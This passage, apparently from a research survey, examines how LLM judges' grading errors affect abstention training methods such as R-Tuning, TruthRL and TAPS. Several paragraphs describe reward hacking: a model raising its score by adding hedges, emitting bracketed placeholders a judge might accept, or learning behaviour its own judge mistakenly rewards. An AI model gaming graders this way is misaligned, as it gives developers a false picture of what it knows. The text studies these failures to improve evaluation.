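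FISCORE worked despite these errors. After training with it on one dataset, Llama-3-8B scored 70.8 on TriviaQA on a combined measure of answering known questions and declining unknown ones, compared with 65.0 for the best competing method. On test questions from the training dataset, however, R-Tuning scored 79.0 and FISCORE 74.3.

The evaluation can also get equivalence wrong, because An and Xu used string matching to decide which questions the starting model could answer. If string matching rejects a correct answer, the question counts as unknown, and the trained model gets credit for declining to answer it.

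### Mistaking an abstention for a wrong answer

A grader with three verdicts can also confuse abstentions with wrong answers, and mistakes in either direction encourage guessing. If it marks 20% of abstentions as wrong and makes no other mistakes, the average reward for abstaining is −0.2, and answering has a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above 40%. If it instead marks 20% of wrong answers as abstentions, the threshold is about 44%.

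Admitting uncertainty can change a verdict from incorrect to abstention, even when the rest of the answer stays the same. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* proposes a method called TAPS, whose judge prompt includes a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. The answer "Malia" is incorrect because it leaves out Sasha, but if the model adds that it isn't sure about the other child, the answer counts as an abstention. The model has shown the same knowledge both times, but under a three-valued reward the added sentence would raise its score by a full point.

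The prompt also states several times that a placeholder, such as the word "person" in brackets, is incorrect. Presumably some model had produced such replies, and a judge that accepted them would let the model earn rewards without answering.

When people checked the verdicts of five judges on 300 responses, they found confusion between abstentions and wrong answers in only four of 1,500 verdicts. But the models being judged had to put a short final answer in a box, which makes "I don't know" easy to recognize. Abstentions would be harder to recognize in longer answers with hedges scattered through them.

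Pan and colleagues used a much smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which identified abstentions through pattern matching and semantic analysis. The same model graded the final results, so TIAR may have learned behaviour that was then mistakenly rewarded in its evaluation. In an earlier comparison with human annotations, this judge was 82.3% accurate.

### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"), published in October 2026, does not teach the model to abstain. The developer trains the model with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then uses a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. The developer can change the score's cutoff at any time.

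To make the case for TAPS, the researchers first compared methods at the same coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered, because a model that answers only the easiest 5% of questions will make few mistakes. They applied semantic entropy to untrained models and set the cutoff to match TruthRL's coverage. The starting model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those declined using semantic entropy. TruthRL still made fewer mistakes overall because training had improved its answers, but ordinary accuracy training can do the same.

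The best version of TAPS used a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is correct. At matched coverage, this version's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's and 8.1 points below R-Tuning's. It beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of its lead over TruthRL came from a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models. The results therefore suggest that TAPS is as good as TruthRL and more flexible, but not clearly more accurate.

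Separating the two steps also limits the damage from random grading errors. These errors can slow accuracy training, but they never make abstaining the better choice, because it earns the same −1 as a rejected answer. A probe trained on noisy verdicts should learn the probability that the grader accepts an answer, *a* + *Jq*. As long as *J* is positive, this probability rises with the probability of being correct, so the probe still ranks answers properly. If the grader was too strict, the developer can lower the cutoff. With TruthRL, the developer can add a confidence score to withhold more answers, but can't use it to recover answers the model never gave.

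Che and colleagues recommend a similar separation. Their model must answer every question during training, and it learns to report a confidence from 0 to 1 that matches how often it is right. If the grader rejected 40% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, a model that is always right would learn to report 0.6. A developer who knew these rates could lower the cutoff for answering from 0.5 to 0.3 to restore the intended threshold. This correction works only if the errors are random. Che and colleagues also limit their claims to grading by a program, because a judge may give credit for hedged answers.

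TAPS still depends on equivalence decisions at several points. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge sets the reward for accuracy training, and the probe needs answers labelled correct or incorrect. If the grader consistently rejects a certain wording, the probe can learn to rate correct answers with that wording as likely wrong. The version of TAPS that uses semantic entropy instead of a probe clusters ten extra answers per question, and it can withhold correct answers if equivalent ones are put in separate clusters.

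Another judge, gpt-oss-20b, graded the final test, and its verdicts matched human labels on 91% of the 300 responses the researchers checked. It wrongly rejected 25 correct answers and wrongly accepted one response, so the reported error rates are probably too high. The false rejections made up eight of 100 responses from the untrained models, nine of 100 from the models trained for accuracy and eight of 100 from TruthRL. This nearly even spread suggests that they did little to distort the comparison. The researchers didn't include the Qwen judge that set the training rewards in this check, and repeated mistakes by that judge could do more harm because the model learns from its verdicts.
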